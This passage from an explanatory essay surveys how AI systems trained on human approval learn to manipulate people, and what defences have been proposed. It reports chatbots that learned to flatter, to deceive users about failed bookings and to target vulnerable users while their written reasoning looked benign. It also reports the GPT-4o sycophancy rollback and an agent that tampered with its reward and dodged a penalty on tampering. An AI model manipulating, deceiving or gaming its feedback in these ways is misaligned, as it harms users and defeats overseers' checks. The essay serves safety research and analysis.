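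These disagreements matter most for the extreme scenarios. An AI system can exploit a familiar weakness without having an overall goal of getting high ratings. For example, it could develop a habit of using emotive language because such language has earned approval before.

### Training on feedback from vulnerable users

Researchers had evidence of milder versions of this problem before they studied deliberate attempts to optimise for users' approval. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One of their tests adds a remark such as "I think the answer is [wrong answer]" to a quiz question and checks whether the chatbot becomes less accurate. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions.

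In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another copy of the model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, though GPT-4o-mini did the rating in conversations about risky choices. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot with KTO, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

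The simulated users gave high ratings for the wrong reasons in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What tended to earn high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as stealing or drinking | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip, table or ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, discourage the user from booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
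| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to make the choice, which then went well | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found similar behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, a different training method that used only the best conversations produced similar results.

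At first, every simulated user could be swayed this way. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by giving most users sensible reactions. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which described some as gullible or dependent on it and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

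The profile matters because bad advice costs the chatbot approval from everyone else. Suppose it raises a vulnerable user's rating by g and lowers another user's rating by l. If the chatbot can't tell users apart and a fraction p are vulnerable, bad advice pays only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

At p = 0.02, bad advice would be advantageous only if g were more than 49 times l. If the chatbot can identify vulnerable users perfectly, any g greater than zero is enough.

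In another version of the experiment, half of the users were vulnerable, but their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. The profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first.

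They also tried giving both groups identical opening messages and no profile, so the chatbot could tell the groups apart only by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

This is good evidence that exploitation doesn't require an explicit model of human weakness. The researchers trained the chatbot directly on simulated ratings, without a separate component to predict what would sway people. A language model may have learned a lot about gullibility from its earlier training on human writing. But it couldn't have learned there that people who like red are easier to influence, because the researchers invented that connection.

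The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to pursue ratings. It may instead have learned a narrow rule, such as "encourage people who like red". The researchers could test this by making users who like blue the vulnerable ones, without training the chatbot further. A chatbot that pursued ratings should then change its behaviour if it could detect how users were reacting, while one that followed the narrow rule would continue as before.

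When the researchers had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning, the text nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user, and in rare cases gave a harmful motive. A developer who looked for openly malicious reasoning would therefore probably miss most of the harmful advice. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this result doesn't establish why the chatbot gave the advice.

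Standard tests could miss it too. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on Sharma's tests of sycophancy or on a test of toxic language. In the therapy setting with 2% vulnerable users, the difference disappeared. Filtering out conversations that another AI model rated harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

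The main limitation is that the researchers created the weaknesses that the chatbot exploited. They instructed language models to act as vulnerable users, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for risky choices to turn out well. The results therefore can't show how often real users reward harmful advice. The researchers argue that testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that Wen's study of human evaluators makes their findings more credible. But misleading an evaluator about code is very different from encouraging a person to steal.

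Their results probably apply more to ordinary users than to paid raters. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. A user's own messages give it much more information about that user.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar failure soon appeared in ChatGPT, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company started withdrawing the update three days later.

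OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the answer was good or only that it was pleasant to read.

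OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks before release didn't look for it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company asked testers to focus on tone and style, without specifically mentioning sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But users liked it in A/B tests, which compare people's reactions to two versions, and this persuaded the company to release it.

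The A/B tests and the thumbs-up ratings both measured reported approval. If flattery had inflated one, it would probably have inflated the other, so the tests were not an independent check on the ratings. OpenAI would have needed a different kind of evidence, such as what users thought of the advice a week later.

OpenAI attributed the flattery to a change in the balance of its reward signals, not to a model of users' psychological weaknesses. Unlike the experiments by Williams and colleagues, this case involved real people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. But the case is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once and investigated its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the training without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappears.

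### Predicting people and persuading them

Researchers have also built explicit models of individual people and used them to influence an outcome. In *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Wang and colleagues modelled how people respond to everyday moral dilemmas. They recruited 200 people, who each gave yes-or-no answers to 300 dilemmas. They first trained a language model on the answers of a group, then adjusted a copy for each person using about 200 of that person's own answers.

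The personal models weren't very accurate. They predicted an individual's choices correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the group model. The researchers then took pairs of people and selected dilemmas on which the two people's models disagreed. They compared the results with those for dilemmas chosen using a model that hadn't learned from anyone's answers.

| Dilemmas selected with | Pairs who disagreed | Disagreements in the predicted direction |
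|---|---|---|
| Personal models | 43% | 77% |
| A model without this training | 37% | 48% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that pairs disagreed in the predicted way on about 33% of the dilemmas selected with personal models and 18% of the others. This is a substantial improvement, given that the personal models were only a few percentage points better than the group model at predicting individuals.

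Deng and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as manipulating human behaviour. They chose which questions to ask and didn't try to change anyone's answer. If two people disagree about whether to report a friend for cheating, asking them reveals a disagreement they already had.

An AI system can still exploit people by choosing which questions to ask. To divide a town council, for example, it could keep raising the subjects on which members disagreed. It could also bring some decisions to Hugh and send elsewhere any he would probably reject. An explicit model of each person was central to this kind of influence, and even a rather inaccurate one helped.

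Persuasion seems to depend less on such models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. They found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

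The final experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. AI systems were more than three times as effective at raising money as canvassers from a British fundraising company. This is stronger evidence of a practical effect than the fictional donations that Genç and colleagues measured in their study of emotional chatbots.

The researchers found several signs that the AI systems' advantage came from providing more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If the AI's advantage had come mainly from detecting each person's weaknesses, slowing it down should have mattered less, although a slower AI would also have had fewer chances to use any it detected.

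The experiments measured persuasion, which isn't always manipulation. Someone who donates after learning what a charity does may have made a better decision. But a large amount of information can also mislead if the AI selects it to support one side. The flood assistant did this when it listed four real advantages of plan B and didn't mention the neighbouring village. Hugh would have had less time to notice the omission if the assistant had listed 20 advantages at once.

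### Exploitation by trial and error

Most of this evidence suggests that a system can learn to exploit people without an explicit model of their weaknesses. In Hugh's example, suppose a system tries all four proposals and records his ratings, which have a standard deviation of 0.2 for each proposal. Emotive B's average rating is 0.10 higher than that of emotive A, the next highest. After 32 ratings of each proposal, or 128 in total, the expected gap is twice its standard error. The system can learn to choose emotive B from these ratings without representing which proposals are emotive or that Hugh has emotions.

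A model of what sways him would still give the system advantages. It could predict his reaction to a new appeal without testing it on him, and in their first conversation it could use what it had learned from other people. It could also reject thousands of weak attempts before showing him anything, giving him fewer chances to become suspicious. However, a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect 128 ratings with almost no effort.

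Leaving the wording out of the approval model may not help much either. Suppose a system starts by proposing each plan equally often, in plain wording half the time. The same idealised training as in the example of stressed raters multiplies the probability of each proposal by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the proposal's average reward and λ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. The reward could come from Hugh's own ratings, or from a frame-blind model that gives 0.71 to plan A and 0.79 to plan B whatever the wording.

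| Source of the reward | λ | Proposals for plan B | Hugh's average rating | Average rating after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Hugh's own ratings | 0.10 | 64% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Hugh's own ratings | 0.05 | 84% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Frame-blind model | 0.10 | 69% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Frame-blind model | 0.05 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Training on Hugh's own ratings makes him happier with the proposals at first and less happy with them the next day. The frame-blind model doesn't encourage emotive wording, because it gives a proposal the same score with or without it. But it leads to plan B about as often as training on Hugh's own ratings does, and his considered ratings end up just as low.

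Training the frame-blind model on proposals with randomly chosen wording would have put plan A ahead. But this protection would last only as long as the system never learned directly from Hugh's reactions, because 128 reactions would be enough to reveal that emotive wording works.

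## Keeping detailed models of people out of the system

Some researchers have proposed going further than leaving the wording out of an approval model. They would build AI systems that have detailed models of the physical world but very little information about minds. Such a system could design a flood barrier, but it would have no model of what makes people approve one.

### The behaviorist genie

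Yudkowsky calls his version of this idea a behaviorist genie, which Arbital defines as an AI whose designers have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out orders of limited scope rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists like B. F. Skinner, who worked at a time when their colleagues looked down on talk about what happens inside people's heads.

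Yudkowsky hopes that the restriction would avoid several difficulties. The AI would struggle to deceive or manipulate its programmers without a good model of them. It would not commit what Bostrom calls "mind crime" by creating simulations of people so detailed that the simulations could suffer. It would not spend time imagining hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. If the limit also covered the AI's own mind, the AI would find it harder to improve itself, though it might still be able to invent advanced technology.

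To enforce the limit, designers would need a class of models that are clearly too simple to be conscious, and a reliable way to notice every time the AI tries to model a person or anything people affect. For example, the AI might be allowed to forecast river levels, but not how many residents will leave when a flood siren sounds. Human monitors could approve each new subject, though this would be difficult if the AI started modeling a new one every second. The designers could also make an exception for the programmers, letting the AI model their intentions in more detail, but not enough to manipulate them.

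A simple model can still be harmful. A list of Hugh's average past rating for each plan would probably be simple enough for any approved class, but that list is the frame-blind model, which favours plan B. The restriction would stop the AI from planning how to word a proposal but wouldn't remove the effect of wording from the ratings it learned from.

Yudkowsky called the restriction very severe, since it would block several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value. Christiano replied that the idea was too improbable to work on yet. He said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he doubted that they would gain much. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

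### Harder audits and worse bugs

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They asked researchers to put more effort into systems that don't model people, but didn't ask them to abandon systems that do. Their examples of human models include an accurate predictor of whether people would approve of a described outcome, so their warnings apply to every approval model.

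Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to audit if the AI models people. Suppose developers ask an AI to design a city's transit system, test it on invented cities, and get back sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. If the AI knows about transit but not about people, a design that looks good is probably good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If the AI also models people, it may have found a design that appeals to the auditors whether or not it is good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

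An audit can become uninformative when the system maximises the auditor's predicted rating, as Hugh's plans show. Suppose again that he rejects any proposal he rates below 0.60. If a system picked the plan and the wording at random, the four possible proposals would be equally likely, and Hugh would reject only the plain version of B. Two of the three that pass are for A, the better plan, so passing raises the chance that he has it from 1/2 to 2/3. A system that maximises his predicted rating always submits B in emotive wording, which passes, so his approval gives him no evidence about which plan is better.

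Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving out human models wouldn't completely solve the problem. Developers who reject bad designs and debug the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only between versions of the system, so Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to be weaker than in a search that aims at approval throughout.

They also argue that bugs are worse in a system that models people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving AI, it fails to solve puzzles. If the goal is an accurate description of what people want, the same mistake produces an AI that pursues what they most want to avoid. A faulty system that understands psychology well could also predict which loopholes people would overlook and how to hide its activity from them.

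Kumar and Garrabrant also describe some more speculative risks. Criminals or hostile states might threaten things people value to control an AI that cares about those things. A system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, although they think this adds only a little risk.

### The argument with Rohin Shah

When forum readers later voted on the best posts of 2019, the essay ranked lower than its admirers had hoped. Garrabrant had been promoting the idea for years and thought it hadn't caught on because he had no good answer when people asked what to do instead. The most concrete plan he offered was to build an AI that does science without modelling people, use it to turn Jupiter into a computer, and then run a safe procedure that needs an enormous amount of computation. He admitted that describing this plan mostly draws attention to how unrealistic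 it is.

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay about manipulation but thought that losing independent audits mattered far less than getting the design right. He added that an audit checks whether a system has acted in line with people's preferences, so a system that passes must already contain some information about those preferences. He wasn't very worried about the reversed goal, because he didn't expect anyone to build a powerful AI by inserting a mathematical description of human values that nobody could later correct.

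Garrabrant answered that the essay had failed to convey his real reason. He thinks some reasoning about people is safe, but that it is very hard to separate from the dangerous kind. He finds it easier to draw a boundary around subjects like transistors that excludes people. Developers might then be able to watch a system much more capable than themselves and know that it wasn't misbehaving. This is a better argument than the one about bugs, because it requires only a boundary that an observer can check. It also fits the trouble philosophers have had in separating manipulation from advice. An observer could notice that a program for designing transistors had started to model its users without settling that dispute.

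Shah preferred to place tasks on a spectrum, with transistor design near one end and marketing near the other, because he thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. He was willing to steer AI towards science and manufacturing, but saw no reason to avoid human feedback on those tasks. In a recorded conversation in 2021, Garrabrant persuaded him that the feedback also affects what a system learns about people, because they reveal more about themselves when they judge how an AI reasons as well as its results. Shah guessed that this might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number he said he had made up, but would barely change the amount for a marketing system.

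That creates a trade-off, because supervising an AI's reasoning is also a safety measure. Without it, a system may learn to reason in ways nobody understands. Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. An AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the people who controlled those resources, and it might learn quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on the approach forever. He thought it had only a small chance of being enough by itself, but that it deserved attention because its risks differ from those of the usual approach. Shah considered the usual approach more than a hundred times as likely to work.

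### Following orders without predicting people

An approval model has to contain some model of the person, so a system with no models of people can't predict approval. The AI could instead ask people whether they approve. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this alternative in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*.

Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without predicting the user about as well as an approval-directed agent does. To obey "do no harm", for example, it would have to predict what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky thought a cautious AI could work with a less detailed model of people. It could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would try to avoid all side effects, whether or not anyone would mind them, and report any large ones it expected so that a person could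 check them.

Asking takes time, and Christiano expected it to become impractical when people needed AI help to answer and those AI systems had questions of their own. He proposed a "pseudo-genie" that occasionally consults a person and otherwise acts on its prediction of the answer. He claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or the original genie would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this holds only if nothing else changes. If the system has answered 99 questions on Hugh's behalf and then asks him the hundredth, he hasn't followed the project and may answer differently than if he had. The system might also send him different messages than the original genie would have, including some that influence him.

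Keeping detailed models of people out of AI systems would rule out teaching, therapy and most of what people use chatbots for. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even the transit problem requires some knowledge of passengers, and that an AI that only proves theorems wouldn't obviously lead to a better future. Some researchers want AI to model people in more detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning what each user wants, but warns that such a model would also capture which emotional appeals work best on that user. *HumanLLM* (2026) describes training a model to imitate human biases, and advises against using it for negotiation or political messaging. Both warnings support the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them, though neither is a measurement.

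Keeping an AI ignorant of manipulation would also make manipulation harder to avoid. An AI that can't represent manipulation can't refuse to write a manipulative letter, or warn Hugh that a contractor's proposal plays on his fears. It might write manipulative text itself without being able to notice. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites a finding that language models often manipulate even when their instructions seem harmless. The defenders' best answer is that a system for designing transistors doesn't write letters, but that answer doesn't apply to a chatbot.

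### Knowing but not using

A less drastic option is to let the system represent manipulable factors but keep that information from the part that chooses actions. In Hugh's case, a frame-aware model could pass only his predicted ratings for plain wording to a second component, which would use them to choose A. The proposal would follow a fixed template. The frame-aware model could still warn Hugh about emotive wording in other people's proposals.

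Arbital's list of unsolved problems includes the similar problem of how an AI could explain things to its programmers "without putting the programmers inside an argmax", meaning without searching for whatever explanation makes them respond best.

The separation would fail if the second component learned from Hugh's actual reactions. It might also find ways to appeal to him that count as part of the plan, such as naming the flood barrier after his late mother. Developers would therefore have to restrict both what the second component learns from and what it can see.

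A language model doesn't come with separate components, so developers would have to create the division inside one network. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to think training can be selective, though it didn't test manipulation. Safety training made language models less inclined to attribute minds to things such as chatbots and robots, without disrupting their theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. When the researchers disabled the effect of safety training, the models attributed minds much more readily again, so the training had suppressed the tendency without erasing it.

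### Removing the knowledge from language models

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their leading systems on enormous amounts of human text. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that language models can acquire this way. It also reports that ordinary safety training mostly hides such knowledge and that even methods designed to erase it are usually easy to reverse.

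Recent methods have had more success by intervening during the model's initial training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for an unwanted subject. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved part. They switch that part off while the network learns from text labelled as safe, and they let unlabelled text change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part's weights to zero.

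The researchers removed most of a small model's knowledge of Spanish, then weakened the biology knowledge of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When some text was mislabelled, their method worked better than deleting the unwanted text, because unlabelled Spanish still tended to change mainly the reserved part of the model. Restoring the biology model's normal performance on biology took retraining on 92 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model treated with an older erasing method. Recovery after strict deletion of biology and related subjects also took 92 million, so the new method's advantage over strict deletion is that it keeps more of the model's other knowledge.

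*DETER* (2026) combines deletion with active suppression of the subject during training. By its measure, the combination more than doubled resistance to retraining compared with deletion alone, at every model size tested.

Psychology would be harder to filter out of training data than biology. Biology has dedicated Wikipedia articles, but evidence of what flatters or frightens people is spread through novels, emails, advertisements and arguments. Labels are unreliable even for narrow subjects. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of what it removed was harmless. Filtering out everything that reveals how people react to wording would remove much of the text that teaches a model to write.

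Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, although they wanted to understand theory of mind rather than remove it. They looked for the parameters that mattered most on stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam thinks is in it. The researchers then overwrote those parameters, in some cases as few as 0.001% of the total.

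| Model | Average score on the stories, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 60.8 → 51.7 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

The change also made most of the affected models worse at copying text and at a general test of knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism that encodes word positions. The score of Jamba, which doesn't use that mechanism, didn't fall. The instruction-tuned Llama model improved on the question about Sam's false belief, from 87.5 to 96. Its average fell mainly because it did worse on control stories, such as ones in which the character knows the truth. The change seems to have disrupted the models' reading more than it removed their knowledge of minds.

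Even if the knowledge were removed cleanly, it would have to stay removed after release. At 500 tokens per conversation, 92 million tokens is 184,000 conversations, which a popular chatbot could collect very quickly. The comparison is rough, because relearning persuasion might take more or less text than relearning biology. But a chatbot trained on users' ratings may not need to recover the general knowledge, as Williams and colleagues' experiment with favourite colours showed.

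## Using an approval model without rewarding manipulation

Because a chatbot needs some knowledge of people, some researchers would keep the approval model but change how the system uses it, so that swaying Hugh earns no reward.

### Scoring plans in a fixed wording

A developer can score every plan in plain wording, regardless of the wording Hugh reads. Plan A then scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55. The system gains nothing from writing emotively, because its wording doesn't affect the score. This method requires a frame-aware model, or one trained only on plain proposals.

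The developer could also score each plan x by its worst predicted rating over a set of wordings f:

score(x) = min over f of E[y | x, f].

Both of Hugh's plans score lowest in plain wording, so A wins by the same margin. This rule is useful when the system writes its own proposals, because adding a more flattering version of plan B to the set can't raise B's minimum, which is its score.

A system that favoured B could still write an off-putting version of A. If Hugh would give that version 0.50, A's score drops to 0.50 and B wins. The developer therefore has to control which versions count and give every plan the same number of them. The lowest of several predictions tends to be too low, so a plan with fewer versions would have an advantage.

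Worst-case scoring can also reject the better plan. Suppose plan D protects a nursing home, but the plain wording mentions the residents so briefly that Hugh overlooks them. He rates D at 0.50 in plain wording, 0.80 in emotive wording and 0.80 after a day (invented figures). D's score is its lowest rating, 0.50, so it loses to A, even though he rates A at only 0.72 after a day.

Somebody also has to choose the standard wording. Choosing the emotive version would select B. Even a plain template could favour B if its headings were cost, completion date and number of homes protected, because the writer could fill them all in without mentioning the neighbouring village. Adding a heading for people who would be worse off would probably lower Hugh's rating of B.

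Whoever writes the template therefore makes part of the decision. The developer may want Hugh to accept proposals, Hugh speaks for his own town, and nobody asks the villagers for a rating. It would help to settle the template before anyone knows which plans it will describe, and to let the villagers object to it. A developer could also make "neutral" measurable by picking the template whose ratings best match a sample of Hugh's ratings after a day, though someone would still have to choose which facts he gets.

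In *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, Christiano specifies the rater's circumstances. He suggests asking what he himself would say about an action after a few hours at his desk "under completely normal conditions". This deals with hunger, fatigue and haste, but the way someone describes the action to him could still affect his answer.

### Letting the person as they are now judge the plan

A system might influence Hugh for months before he reads a proposal. Demski discusses a possible defence in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, starting from "wireheading", in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward instead of doing its task. A standard reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive, which gives it a reason to interfere. An agent that judges plans by its current utility function has no such reason. If it considers rewriting the function to give everything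 a high score, its current function will normally rate that plan badly.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the score depends on how much a person likes the plan, because an agent can manipulate people as well as software. He presents approval-directed agents, which choose each action by its predicted approval, as a similar solution. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes explains the parallel by noting that if the person's current self evaluates the plans, a plan to brainwash them will generally score badly, because the brainwashing hasn't happened yet.

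Suppose an assistant could spend six months making Hugh more afraid of floods and then propose plan B. By that point, Hugh might give the proposal an approval score of 0.95. But the assistant has to consider what Hugh would think today of the whole scheme, including the six months of frightening him, and he would probably hate it.

Christiano also claims that such agents fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to act half-heartedly rather than pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh would soon notice, unless he deliberately approved of actions that hid the mistake. If Arthur is cleverer than expected, he merely wastes some of his intelligence. Christiano contrasts this with an agent with the wrong goal, which would have a motive to conceal the problem.

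This is convincing if apathy makes Hugh give every proposal 0.50, because Arthur then has nothing to pursue. It is less convincing if apathy makes Hugh rely on first impressions, because he would then give the emotive version of plan B 0.85, and Arthur would propose it every time. The town would still get the worse plan, even though Arthur had no hidden aim.

The second claim is that Arthur needn't exploit errors in Hugh's ratings. Christiano accepts that an agent searching for the highest rating might find actions that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand them. He proposes making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation only because Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would presumably not approve of a search for wording that misleads him, so Arthur would not run one.

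That would help against rare errors that only a determined search could find. But Hugh's error about plan B is common, and Arthur can find it by comparing four ordinary proposals, which Hugh would consider reasonable. Christiano also doesn't claim to know how to build such an agent. He says the most important question for further work is probably whether designers can avoid goal-directed behaviour inside it.

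Today's Hugh can reject influence that would come later, but a persuasive description of the plan he is judging can influence him now, which is harder to protect against. Suppose he gives 0.10 to the action "Describe plan B emotively, because you will then overrate it" and 0.80 to "Help people understand what a flood would do to the families on the riverbank", even though both could describe the same message.

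An approval model has the same weakness even if the real Hugh never reads anything. In Christiano's version, a question-answering system is asked how good Hugh would consider "the action *a*", so *a* has to be described in words. The designer could require a fixed template here too, or a description that mentions any expected effect on Hugh's judgement. The system would then need to recognise such effects, which is difficult when people disagree about where manipulation begins.

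### Pride and imagined approval

Byrnes thinks human pride works like evaluation by the current person. In his example, Alex takes pride in his honesty because someone he greatly admires values honesty. Alex would love that person's approval, and he could get it by tricking them into thinking he is honest. He might be sure the trick would work. But the person he imagines while planning it would be appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad to him.

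Byrnes attributes this feeling to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", and hopes that something similar could work in AI systems loosely modelled on the brain. He doesn't claim that pride always outweighs other motives, so Alex might still go ahead. For Byrnes's purposes, it is enough that some people sometimes act this way even when they are confident nobody will find out, because that shows a generally intelligent mind can work like this.

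Pride in honesty would discourage lying, but it might not discourage vivid language or carefully selected facts. Someone can sincerely describe the families on the riverbank, leave out the village, and still think of himself as honest. If a system has merely learned which phrases earn high ratings, an imagined critic may find no trick in its plan to object to.

One problem Byrnes leaves open is the possible gap between the learned substitute's judgements and the real person's. A commenter asks what would close this gap, since imagined approval doesn't receive feedback the way real approval does. Byrnes replies that he has no plan for building a safe AI and is using pride as a case study, much as the Wright brothers studied birds.

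As a partial remedy, Christiano suggests that Hugh make Arthur consult him sometimes in high-stakes situations, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then also ask in some cases where he only thinks he knows. This would expose some errors in the model, but Arthur would still write the questions and could frame them to influence Hugh's answers.

The other problem is competence, because if the imagined person judges every step of the AI's thinking, the AI can't easily use ideas that the person doesn't understand. In Byrnes's example, an AI inventing nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up, and no supervisor could say whether that was worth trying. Demski similarly worries that approval-directed agents might not be able to compete with systems that plan ahead.

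Another commenter suggests rewarding the AI when a simulated person understands its explanations. That could widen the range of ideas the person can judge. It would also reward the AI for making the simulated person feel they understand, so a developer would need a test of understanding that doesn't rely on the person's report.

### Rating something other than the action taken

Developers can also change training so that a successful attempt to influence the rating doesn't reinforce the behaviour behind it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

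Suppose an assistant can either work on a plan or flatter Hugh. Hugh would rate the work 0.70 and the flattery 0.50 if he were not influenced, but flattery adds 0.30 to whatever rating he gives next. In ordinary training, the work receives a reward of 0.70 and the flattery 0.80, so the assistant learns to flatter.

With decoupled approval, the assistant might flatter Hugh and then ask him to rate the work. If it starts by choosing each action half the time, flattery raises both ratings by an average of 0.15. The work then averages 0.85 and the flattery 0.65. The gap is still the true 0.20, so the assistant learns to work.

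In general, let δ(k) be the true approval for the action k in the question, and c the amount that tampering adds. If the probability of choosing k under the current policy is π(k), a standard training method changes the policy in proportion to the rating times the gradient of log π(k). That gradient averages zero. Because c doesn't depend on k, it drops out:

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)].

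Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated three-dimensional room, where an agent collected apples. The environment stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. These are the results for the main policy-gradient methods and the comparisons:

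| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent trained with decoupled approval tampered as little as one trained with feedback it couldn't alter. Most of the improvement came from considering only the approval for the current step, which both approval methods do. The agent then had no reason to look for blocks, and tampered only when it came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

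The penalty did not reduce tampering. The agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. Similarly, a developer who penalised an assistant for recognisably manipulative phrases could find that it learned to manipulate people without using them.

The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand on the true scores. Real people would be slower and less accurate. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action can raise its own rating. They call such actions "self-aggrandizing".

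Emotive wording in a proposal does this. If the assistant uses emotive wording to ask Hugh about plan B, he rates the plan 0.85 whatever the assistant did beforehand. The wording is part of the question, so separating the question from the action doesn't remove the wording's effect. Decoupled approval therefore works better against flattery in the rest of the conversation than against a persuasive proposal. The researchers suspect that the method could tolerate self-aggrandizing actions if they were rare enough, but haven't proved it.

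### Giving no credit for changes of mind

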